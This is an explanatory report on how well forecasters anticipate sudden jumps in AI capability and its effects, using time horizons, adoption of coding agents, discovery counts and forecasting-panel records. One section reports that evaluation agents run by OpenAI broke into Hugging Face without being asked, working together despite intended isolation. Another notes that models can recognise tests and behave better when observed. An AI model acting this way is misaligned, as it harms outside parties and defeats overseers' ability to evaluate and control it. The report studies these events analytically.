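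Agreements between companies could have a larger effect. Amodei wants developers in democratic countries to coordinate, but says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". If all the leading companies kept improving their internal models but waited longer to release them, the public trend would flatten and then rise sharply when the models came out. If they slowed the improvement itself, they would have much less to release later. This too is an inference, because no such agreement has been tried. To distinguish delayed releases from slower progress, forecasters would need to know when each model finished training as well as when the public could first use it.

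## Can sudden effects on the world be foreseen?

AI can change the world suddenly even while models improve at their usual pace. A model has little effect until people decide to use it, and many people may decide within a few weeks of each other. A forecaster who predicts capability correctly can therefore still be surprised by its effects.

### When a tool becomes worth using

Suppose a programmer needs an hour to write a piece of code. She could give the job to an AI agent, but she would need half an hour to explain the task and check the result. If the agent fails, she has to write the code herself. On average, the job takes her:

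time with the agent = explaining and checking + chance of failure × time to do the work

This is less than an hour when:

success rate > explaining and checking ÷ time to do the work

The right-hand side is the break-even reliability, which is 50% here.

| Agent's success rate | Average time per job | Faster choice |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 66 minutes | Write the code herself |
| 45% | 63 minutes | Write the code herself |
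| 55% | 57 minutes | Use the agent |
| 60% | 54 minutes | Use the agent |

When the success rate rises from 45% to 55%, she goes from giving the agent none of these jobs to giving it all of them, but she saves only three minutes on each. Her use of the agent jumps even though nothing abrupt has happened inside the model and the benefit is still small.

The break-even point depends heavily on how long it takes to catch and repair errors. If automatic tests cut explaining and checking to six minutes, the agent is worth using once it succeeds more than 10% of the time. But suppose explaining and checking take as long as before, and she misses one failure in five, which later takes five hours to repair. An average failure then adds 1.8 hours of work instead of one, and the break-even point rises from 50% to about 72%.

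In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that METR's best-known chart requires only 50% success, which does not show that a model is reliable. He is right, but people can still use an unreliable tool if its mistakes are easy to catch. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes the broader point that a small gain in a benchmark score could make a large difference in practice, or the reverse. To predict when people will start using a tool, forecasters need to know the success rate at which it becomes worth using, as well as how quickly its success rate is changing.

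### Coding agents in the winter of 2025–26

Programmers' use of AI seems to have jumped in this way. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, told Patel in the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that AI agents could not yet replace an employee or intern because "they just don't work". He had found them "not net useful" for most of his recent work on nanochat, a small system for building a chatbot, because they kept misunderstanding his unusual code.

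He did let a model help rewrite one part in Rust, a programming language fairly new to him. He felt safe because he had tests and a version in another language that he fully understood. This fits the break-even calculation, since that part was easy to check.

Andrej Karpathy's opinion changed within weeks. In late December he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", according to Business Today's *Never felt this behind* (2025). In a January post he estimated that he had written about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In February he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

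The reversal was slightly less dramatic than these quotations suggest. Willison (2025) pointed out in October that Karpathy was using "agent" to mean something like an employee, which is a high standard. In January Karpathy still warned that agents made subtle mistakes and needed close watching. He also said the main benefit was being able to take on more projects rather than working faster.

Other programmers described a similar change. Willison (2026) wrote on 4 January that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were only incrementally better but had crossed "an invisible capability line". In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) reports last writing code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming. Willison (2026) collects further examples in *november-2025-inflection*, including that of Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents. These accounts are not a random sample,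 because people whose work had not changed had less reason to write about it. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR doubts that the effect was that large.

The test scores rose much less abruptly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's time horizons as three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and about six hours for GPT-5.2, released in December. Doubling in four months was roughly the normal pace by then. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours, but Karpathy had already switched to agents.

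A forecaster could have predicted from the trend that agents would be considerably better by December, but not that three hours was too short for many programmers and six hours was enough. Early users gave a better hint. In *A Year Of Vibes*, Ronacher (2025) recalls announcing in June that he was using Claude Code "almost entirely hands-off", about six months before Karpathy's change. But enthusiasts also adopt tools that never catch on, so a forecaster would have to count those false alarms too.

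Even afterwards, programmers took time to recognise the change. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes via Simon Willison*, sahilds1 (2026) quotes Willison as saying that it "took a little while for this to become clear". A monthly survey of how much work programmers gave to agents, and how long they spent checking it, might have revealed the change sooner.

### Did tests foretell the attack on Hugging Face?

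The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' cyber time horizons by how long human experts need for the cybersecurity tasks that the models can complete. In November 2025, it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI lowered this estimate to 4.7 months in February, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and that newer models then exceeded the projections.

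The research firm Lyptus found a similar acceleration. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizons it measured had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models it tested succeeded half the time on tasks of about three hours.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hundreds of agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 26 August, METR published a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

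The cyber tests indicated that AI would soon be able to carry out more serious attacks, but they didn't predict that these agents would attack Hugging Face without being asked to. They measured what a model could do when someone gave it a task. A time horizon also doesn't show whether agents will work together or ignore the limits of a test.

They did not predict the date either. Suppose, as an invented example, that such an attack required a horizon eight times as long as the best model's in November 2025. Those three doublings would have taken until November 2027 at AISI's first rate and January 2027 at its second. A forecaster would also have had to know the required horizon, which can't be derived from the trend. The date also depended partly on when OpenAI ran a large evaluation with barriers that its agents could get past. Better barriers could have prevented the attack without making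 the agents less capable.

Tests of what models choose to do might give more relevant warnings, but models may recognise them. METR's *Notes* describes a study of 19 tests of behaviour and 36 of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

### Have discoveries sped up?

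If AI has begun to have large effects, they should show up in counts of discoveries. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, examines public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms up to August 2026. The two plotted each series and looked for a change in slope, using January 2026 as a possible starting point. They counted discoveries whether or not anyone credited AI, so the results do not depend on developers' claims. However, AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush expect some mistakes remain.

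The clearest acceleration was in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit:

| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | 2026 finds linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | about 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | about 11 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | about 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | about 2.5 times | 26 |

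(The yearly pace assumes that discoveries continue at the same rate for the rest of 2026.)

For Firefox and Microsoft, discoveries linked to AI account for only a small part of the increase. The rest may have come from researchers who used AI without recording it, or from companies that searched harder because they feared that attackers would use AI. Harm rose much less than the number of discoveries. According to the security company VulnCheck, new vulnerabilities rose by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but those that attackers were known to exploit rose by only 10%. Attackers can take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the gap may close later.

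Mathematics probably accelerated too, though this is harder to measure. Researchers posted 377 new combinatorics papers in January 2026 and 743 in July, but a paper is not necessarily an important result. Cunningham and Rush therefore also checked lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. AI helped to solve three of these problems in 2026. They consider this weak evidence because such solutions are rare. The evidence may have changed since August, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, which appears on three of the lists.

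None of the seven series on algorithms showed a clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish, for example, had been gaining about 50 rating points a year since 2013 and continued to do so. In a contest to train an image-recognition program as quickly as possible, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before.

Cunningham and Rush find this puzzling, because AI developers report using their own models to make training more efficient. Developers may be keeping their best algorithms secret, or people may be spending much more on AI to find vulnerabilities. AI may also be better at some kinds of discovery than others. Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, since anyone can test a faster algorithm by running it. A forecaster who expected the same model to have similar effects in all three fields would have been wrong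 about at least one.

### Do real workplaces lag behind the tests?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. From Google's and OpenAI's own data, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. The task lengths estimated from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that the length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts predicted.

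Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on the time generally skilled programmers take, while an expert in a particular field might be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is only three or four times. At one doubling every four months, workplaces would then be seven or eight months behind the benchmarks, compared with about 20 months without this correction. If Naam is right about the slower growth, the delay is getting longer.

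An 80% success rate is also higher than many tasks require. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives these success rates for OpenAI's agents:

| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If an agent succeeds at 35% of six-hour tasks, giving it one saves time on average when explaining the task and checking the work takes less than about two hours. OpenAI's researchers seem to find agents worth using, since the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, at customer prices. But the researchers do not pay for this themselves, and work that looks finished can still need substantial correction.

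The trend in success rates is also hard to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The figures exaggerate progress if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, and understate it if they began to delegate harder tasks of the same length.

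Naam's argument is most convincing for work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in METR's November update, METR's researchers scored tests designed by models and considered none of them useful. Even OpenAI, which describes large increases in code and experiments in its September post *Research acceleration* (2026), expects overall progress to grow more slowly than either.

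The main evidence on the other side is METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. In reply, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think much of this speed-up probably came from faster growth in inputs such as spending. They do not establish how much AI itself contributed.

Across the wider economy, change has been slower still. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, while some programmers handed over most of their coding. The survey records only whether a firm uses AI, so a software company whose staff went from giving agents 20% of their work to 80% would count as one user throughout. The survey is good evidence against a sudden spread to new firms, but it could miss a sudden change inside firms that already used AI.

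### When a ruling changes use overnight

A legal decision can also cause a sudden effect without any change in AI capability. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI for suspected privacy violations, and OpenAI soon blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe and found that the Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools to bypass internet blocks also rose. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

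No test of ChatGPT could have predicted this loss of access. The best warning was probably a data leak at OpenAI 11 days earlier, but companies often leak data without being shut out of a country. New laws are easier to anticipate because they usually have a published start date, though a forecaster still has to estimate how companies and users will respond.

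## How well have forecasters anticipated breaks?

AI forecasters can draw on test results, leaks, filings and political decisions, so their record gives a rough idea of how useful these signals are together. Several groups have made dated forecasts that others can check. Most were too low, though not always because the forecasters missed a break.

Suppose a test score has been rising by 10 points a year and now stands at 40, and a forecaster predicts 45 for next year. If the score reaches 50, the trend has continued, and she could have avoided the error by extrapolating it. If it reaches 70, extrapolating would also have given too low a forecast, and only a signal of the coming jump could have helped.

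### Mathematics forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged a forecasting contest that included MATH, a new set of competition mathematics problems. The best model at the time scored about 7%. Forecasters expected the top score to reach about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, roughly three years early. The test was too new for forecasters to have a trend to extrapolate before this jump in scores.

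The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records on questions about world events, and 80 experts. They made forecasts, then tried to persuade one another. In 2025 the institute scored the questions that had been settled, including four on AI. The table shows the average probability that each group had given to progress at least as fast as what happened:

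| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had been about as doubtful as the experts. In a public bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in early 2022, he put the chance of gold by 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

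Both groups expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, so they were not too cautious about every technology. The experts were more accurate on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the settled questions.

It is hard to blame the Olympiad miss on a break. In July 2024, a specialised Google DeepMind system that wrote formal proofs came within one point of a gold medal. The first reasoning models came out after that, ten months before AI reached gold. In 2022, forecasters had no series of Olympiad scores to extend and had to guess how hard the problems would be for AI. Anyone who waited for the 2024 result would have had a good signal a year before the gold.

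### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to Mogensen and Stockton, the institute asks the panel's 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and superforecasters for detailed predictions over periods such as six months, a year and five years.

One question was about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. When researchers introduced the test in June 2025, every model they tried scored zero on these problems. The panel's median forecast for 2026 was 14%, but the best model scored 33%. The initial zeros gave forecasters no trend to extrapolate, and scores on long problems can rise steeply.

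The panel also forecast the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate, with a median of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. METR's chart had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May. METR's longest horizon at 50% success then rose to about a working week by November, so the 80% horizon has almost certainly passed the forecast.

In this case, the panel had a trend to extend. GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes in August 2025, according to tdko, a forum user who checks AI forecasts. The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 implied a doubling about every five and a half months. (This rate is approximate because METR has since revised its scale.) Horizons had been doubling about every seven months over the long run and every four months since 2024, so the forecast fell between the two rates.

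### A good year for forecasters, then a bad one

At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked about 400 people to predict the best scores AI would reach by the end of the year on tests of software engineering, cybersecurity, mathematics, computer use and AI research. The typical forecasts were fairly close. They were much less accurate for AI companies' revenue, which was about twice what people expected.

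Her January 2026 forecasts were less successful. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* soon described them as "much too conservative". She had expected the longest time horizon, at 50% success, to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. A few weeks later, after new results for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought it would exceed 100 hours. By November it was about 40 hours, so her first forecast was too low and the revised one may be too high.

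A rise from about five hours in January to 24 hours by December implies a doubling about every five months. Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research had expected a similar pace, doubling about every five and a half months. He was sceptical of the most dramatic forecasts, and in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* he gave Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 only about a 6% chance. In a later Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he writes that two successive rounds of models exceeded his expectations. He points out that one surprise is normal, because some models are bound to be larger steps than others, but a second soon afterwards is stronger evidence.

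### Would extending the line have done better?

For time horizons, it would. This table starts from five hours at the beginning of 2026 and extends the line for ten months:

| Assumed doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months (the long-run trend) | 13 hours |
| 5.5 months (roughly what the forecasters expected) | 18 hours |
| 4 months (the trend since 2024) | 28 hours |
| Measured by METR | about 40 hours |

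At the forecasters' pace, the result would have been a little more than one doubling short of 40 hours. Extending the recent trend would have removed more than half of that error. The rest could be due to another acceleration or to the large uncertainty in measurements of such long tasks.

The largest part of this miss came from underestimating a trend that had already steepened in 2024. The forecasters probably expected progress to slow partway back to its older pace, which is often sensible after an unusually fast period. But there were signs in 2025 that the older trend was too slow. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* shows four leading models, from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, arriving one to three months ahead of the old seven-month trend. If that trend had still held, some of them should have fallen below it.

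A forecaster still has to decide which trend line to extend. Epoch AI compares possible curves by fitting each one to part of the data and checking how well it predicts the rest. This is a fairer test than choosing whichever curve passes closest to all the points, but it works only once enough new models have come out, because just after an acceleration the old line will still fit most of the data.

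Extrapolation helps with the most common error in these records, which is to expect less progress than the recent trend implies, but it can't help forecasters anticipate breaks. It could not have predicted Minerva's jump on MATH or the change of pace at Anthropic.

### AI 2027 was too fast, then too slow

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises his 2021 forecast of how AI would develop by 2026, but lists some errors. The United States restricted chip exports in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he forecast, and the rise in AI-made propaganda he expected didn't happen.

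*AI 2027* made predictions for 2025 that its authors graded early the next year. They found that progress on the measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of the predictions without numbers were roughly on track. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, rose more slowly than predicted. According to tdko, the best score was about 64% when the scenario came out, and the scenario predicted 85% by the end of August 2025. The best score reached 75%, about half of the expected rise. The scenario's curve for time horizons at 80% success reached four hours by the end of 2025, compared with GPT-5's 25 minutes in August.

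Unlike the panels, the scenario overestimated progress, because it included an acceleration that had not appeared in these measurements. In December 2025, AI Futures Project responded with a new model of AI progress, the *AI Futures Model*, which moved its forecast for the full automation of coding about three to five years later. A significant reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

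METR later dated the start of the acceleration at Anthropic to about two months before the group lowered its forecast of how much AI would help with research. The slow improvement in test scores was evidence against the scenario as a whole, but it was a poor predictor of how much AI would help with research.

### What people expected before METR's report

Researchers had good reasons to distrust the early hints. In Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the median heavy user among its staff reported feeling about twice as productive. Hjalmar Wijk, a METR researcher quoted by the forum user wunan, replied that the card contained very little evidence to rule out an imminent, dramatic acceleration. He also suspected that the staff's estimates were inflated. His suspicion was reasonable because, in a METR experiment earlier that year, experienced programmers believed AI had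 made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

In *My picture of the present in AI*, from the spring of 2026, Greenblatt estimated the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times by the time he wrote. Because engineering is only part of the research, he expected a smaller speed-up in overall progress, which Zvi Mowshowitz reports as 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

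Thomas Kwa of METR came closer to the eventual result. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In an analysis published in July, Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed, and only Claude had checked his arithmetic. Higher output per researcher also does not guarantee equally fast progress in AI models. Still, Kwa published an estimate of a large effect almost four months before METR's report.

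Respondents to METR's survey of technical workers (2026) were more cautious. Their median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. By these figures, the value AI added grew from 0.3 to 1.0 times the value of their work without it in one year, and they expected it to reach only 1.5 times in the next. It is too early to score this forecast.

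In August, Anthropic's private information was already close to METR's result. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of Anthropic's risk report, which gave a central estimate of the speed-up just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. In the same month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), outsiders who had spent years on the question, wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter, though they felt more confident in them.

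METR's team was also surprised by the result. Its report explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research gives diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power, so something else would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate. METR concluded that AI's own work probably grew that fast.

If Greenblatt meant only the part of the speed-up that AI caused, his range is not directly comparable with the reported figure of 1.9. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration to estimate a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times, or 70%, compared with the 15 to 30% Greenblatt expected. At the low end of METR's range, a total speed-up of 1.3 times, AI's part would be 1.24 times, which is within his forecast. His forecast was probably much too low, but METR's evidence does not quite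 rule it out.

He correctly predicted the cause and direction of the change but underestimated its size. His forecast was still better than extending the old trend, which would have given no acceleration.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like this only about a 4% chance. A crude check on such a number is Laplace's rule of succession:

chance of a break next year = (past breaks + 1) ÷ (years observed + 2)

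With seven years of data and no breaks, the rule gives a probability of 1 ÷ 9, or 11%. If the 2024 acceleration counts as a break, the probability rises to 22%. Kokotajlo's 4% may have referred to a narrower event, such as an acceleration of a particular size, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the recent steepening of the trend is a reason to put the probability of another acceleration above a few per cent.

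### The revisions that followed

The AI Futures Project published new forecasts five days after METR's report. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution at Anthropic was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. A year earlier, the group had been moving its forecast dates later because progress looked slower than in the scenario.

Its main milestone is now the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on this happening before 2029. Eli Lifland has moved his median from about 2030 to 2027. All the forecasters in the group now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

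Christiano's warnings also became much more urgent. In 2023 he gave about a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be AI capable of vast projects, such as enclosing the sun with solar collectors. In November 2026, Mother Jones reports, he saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. He was on OpenAI's board by then but was speaking for himself. He also called for a pause. His two forecasts concern different events, and "a reasonable chance" is not a number, so nobody can measure how far his view moved or score the new forecast properly.

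These changes are very large for a report that covers one company and has most of its key evidence redacted. OpenAI's own data from the same month showed only a small increase in pace. Naam's data on AI use at work also fall far below the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Lifland and colleagues also used other evidence, but they describe METR's report as the most important single source.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the revisions were in the right direction but months late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing faster progress. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are now overreacting. Anthropic's September figure of at least 1.5 times supports his complaint about timing.

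However, distrust had been justified when programmers wrongly thought AI was making them faster. The forecasters had to decide how much to believe a company with private data and a reason to impress investors. METR's visit gave them a source they trusted more.

### A date that moved later

On the forecasting website Metaculus, the public's combined prediction for the date of the first "weakly general" AI moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. On 26 July 2026 it was 23 August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The acceleration at Anthropic covered most of that period, so the Metaculus date would have misled anyone who used it as a signal.

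The question's definition may explain much of this. It requires one system to pass a strict version of the Turing test based on a contest that no longer runs, do well on two sets of written questions, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a limited amount of play. A developer may have no interest in putting a single model through all four tests, so forecasters could expect faster progress and still choose a later date for this question.

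The median forecast date can also move later without any bad news. If forecasters always see a 50% chance of success within two years, their median date moves a year later with each year that passes without success. If the date moves later by less than the time that has passed, they expect a shorter wait than before. A forecaster who uses the date as a signal should therefore compare the remaining wait as well.

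### Do AI forecasters do better?

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. In October 2025, superforecasters still led on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of people and models on the same questions, with an average error score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best language model. The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with a range from late 2025 to early 2028. A system built by Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in a Metaculus tournament in the summer of 2025, and AI systems have since begun to win tournaments.

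These results do not show that AI is better at predicting AI progress. The tournaments cover many subjects, including elections, economic figures and international conflicts. A system can do well in them by reading a lot of news and updating hundreds of short-term forecasts every day, but doing so would have revealed little about Anthropic's unreleased models. The AI system that beat specialists at judging research ideas is more relevant, but it needed descriptions of the ideas.

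Language models may also start from an outdated idea of what AI can do, because their training data end months before people use them. They can search for newer results, but they then have to decide whether to believe them, as the human forecasters did with Anthropic's figures. Testing a model on past breaks is unreliable if it learned about them in training, so only forecasts recorded in advance are good evidence.

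Breaks may be too rare for such a test to give a quick answer. There were perhaps two accelerations and two jumps from 2024 to 2026, and some of them are disputed. An AI forecaster could miss all four and still win every tournament in that period on ordinary questions, because the misses would hardly change its score.

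## How can different signals be combined into one forecast and scored?

Between 5 and 10 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold, and the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. To combine these events into a single probability, a forecaster had to decide how much weight to give each one and whether they were separate pieces of evidence. Researchers have several ways to weight a single event, but they have done much less work on overlap between events, which can change a forecast just as much.

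### Which events would change a forecast?

A conditional tree starts with a final outcome and works back to earlier events that would make it more or less likely. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute built such trees for the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The same procedure would also work for a sudden jump in capability.

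The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked for the probability of extinction, then for plausible events that would change that probability significantly. Nobody can score a vague event such as "major progress", so question writers gave most events exact conditions, which produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters made quick estimates for all 75, and the researchers then chose a shorter list for a slower survey that also included 11 experts.

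They ranked the questions by how much each answer would be expected to change a person's forecast:

value of information = chance of the event × shift if it happens + chance of no event × shift if it doesn't

The shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old forecast and the new one, which is zero if nothing changes and positive otherwise. (Simple differences would cancel out, because a consistent forecaster's possible rises and falls average to zero.) Dividing by the highest possible value gives the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer should remove on average:

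| Event | Kind | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the global response does little to prevent a repeat | Harm and political response | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | Political and legal | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI by 2050 because it seeks power | Technical | 1.59% | 3.00% |
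| Experts agree by 2030 that a cheap extinction-level pathogen will be feasible | Technical | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| A leading developer's AI behaves deceptively in a costly incident by 2030 | Technical | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| Governments use AI to help control nuclear weapons by 2030, or nuclear experts worry about AI | Political | 0.68% | Not asked |
| By 2070, spending on computing power is high, making AI safe looks very hard, and politicians pay little attention | Technical and political | 0.54% | 10.19% |
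| No AI by 2070 is both generally capable and aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend | Technical | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The superforecasters expected to learn most from concrete harm, while the experts expected to learn most from whether researchers could make AI safe. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a similar split in another of the institute's projects. The sceptics would change their minds if AI demonstrated dangerous abilities, but theory did not persuade them.

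Questions about political and legal events scored well mainly when the events involved damage caused by AI. A question about an AI arms race between the United States and China, or among companies, reduced the superforecasters' uncertainty by only 0.26%, and one about restrictions on computing power reduced it by 0.13%. None of the rated questions concerned a lawsuit or a company's regulatory filing, so we can't tell from the study whether those are useful.

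The experts also expected to learn far more from events in 2040 or later (5.9% on average) than from events by 2030 (0.63%), which is discouraging for anyone who wants early warning.

These figures are rough because only four to six experts answered each question, so a single person could change the ranking. One superforecaster gave the shut-out from banking, voting and other services a 0.5% chance, but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The event accounted for half of that person's total risk, so the question removed 25% of the uncertainty. Without that answer, the group's average reduction in uncertainty would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%.

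Among questions due to be settled by 2030, McCaslin and colleagues still found that those from the interviews were, on average, nine times as informative as those from popular forecasting websites. But "informative" here means how much people expect an event to change their minds, which may not match how well the event predicts anything. A forecaster who understands AI poorly could expect to learn a lot from an event that has no predictive value.

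Her answers may also contradict one another. If she thinks a research breakthrough has a 40% chance and would make a break 50% likely, she must put the overall chance of a break at 20% or more. Many of the superforecasters initially violated this rule, so the survey checked for violations and asked them to revise their answers.

People can also disagree about which events belong in the tree. *All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting* suggests taking another person's breakdown of a problem and filling in one's own probabilities. This can show whether two people disagree about the probabilities or about how the world works. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators to public forecasts, but none of the deadlines has arrived yet.

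### Turning a scenario into measurements

In *Future Indices* (2020), Michael Page, Catherine Aiken and Dewey Murdick of Georgetown's CSET proposed a method for scenarios that are too broad to forecast directly. Analysts first list the developments that would make a scenario more likely, then choose something measurable for each. A crowd forecasts the measurements, and the analysts look for forecasts that depart from past trends. They then combine the results into an index, giving more weight to the measurements that experts consider most relevant.

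For an acceleration in AI, the scenario might be that AI has begun to do most AI research. Two measurements could be the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews, and the share of a company's computing power that its own internal models use. If forecasters expected both to rise faster than before, the index would go up.

The advantage is that forecasters can find out within months whether they predicted each measurement correctly. However, an index is not a probability, and its weights depend on judgement. It can also count the same change twice if two of its measurements cover nearly the same thing.

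### How reliable is each signal?

A 2026 review from RAND, a US policy research organisation, rates the signals that people commonly use to predict when AGI will arrive. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give these ratings for robustness:

| Signal | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High |
| Capital investment | High |
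| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High |
| Whether scaling laws continue to hold | Medium |
| Predictions of a specific date | Low |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low |

The ratings measure "the consistency and independence of each signal, not its predictive accuracy". Growth in computing power has a high rating partly because it has been regular, but that regularity also makes it a poor signal of a sudden jump. Its independence is also doubtful, since companies spend much of their investment on computing power. The list includes no political or legal signals.

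Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant leading indicator of sudden gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. They would reconsider forecasts of slow progress if AI substantially automated more than half of that research. But they also point out that if research is getting harder, more automation might only keep progress at its current pace.

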